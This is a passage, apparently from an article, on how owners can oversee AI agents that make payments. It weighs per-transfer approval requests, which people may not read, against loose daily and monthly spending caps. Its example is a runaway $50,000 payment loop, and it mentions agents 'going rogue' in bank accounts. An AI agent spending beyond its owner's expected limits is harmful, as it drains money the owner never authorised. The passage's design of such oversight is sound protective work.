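The popular alternative is to ask the owner each time. The TechRadar column *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* calls for an assistant to ask permission for every transfer, and consumers surveyed by PYMNTS want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. People who want these requests may still not read them, as Anthropic found with its paid testers. An owner who receives 40 requests a month can probably read them all, but a company whose agents send 40 an hour can't rely on the person answering to read each one.

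A loose hard limit is often better than a strict rule that needs someone to respond. If the accounting agent normally cost $40 a day, a daily cap of $400 would almost never have interrupted its work, but it would have stopped the $50,000 loop in about half a minute. A slow fault could still waste $400 every day, so the owner also needs a monthly cap.

Loose limits are hardest to justify when a payment is hard to reverse. A supplier may take back the wrong coffee, but a stablecoin payment stays with the recipient unless the recipient chooses to return it. An owner could let the agent reorder from known suppliers without asking but require her approval for the first payment to anyone new. She would then get few enough requests to read each one.
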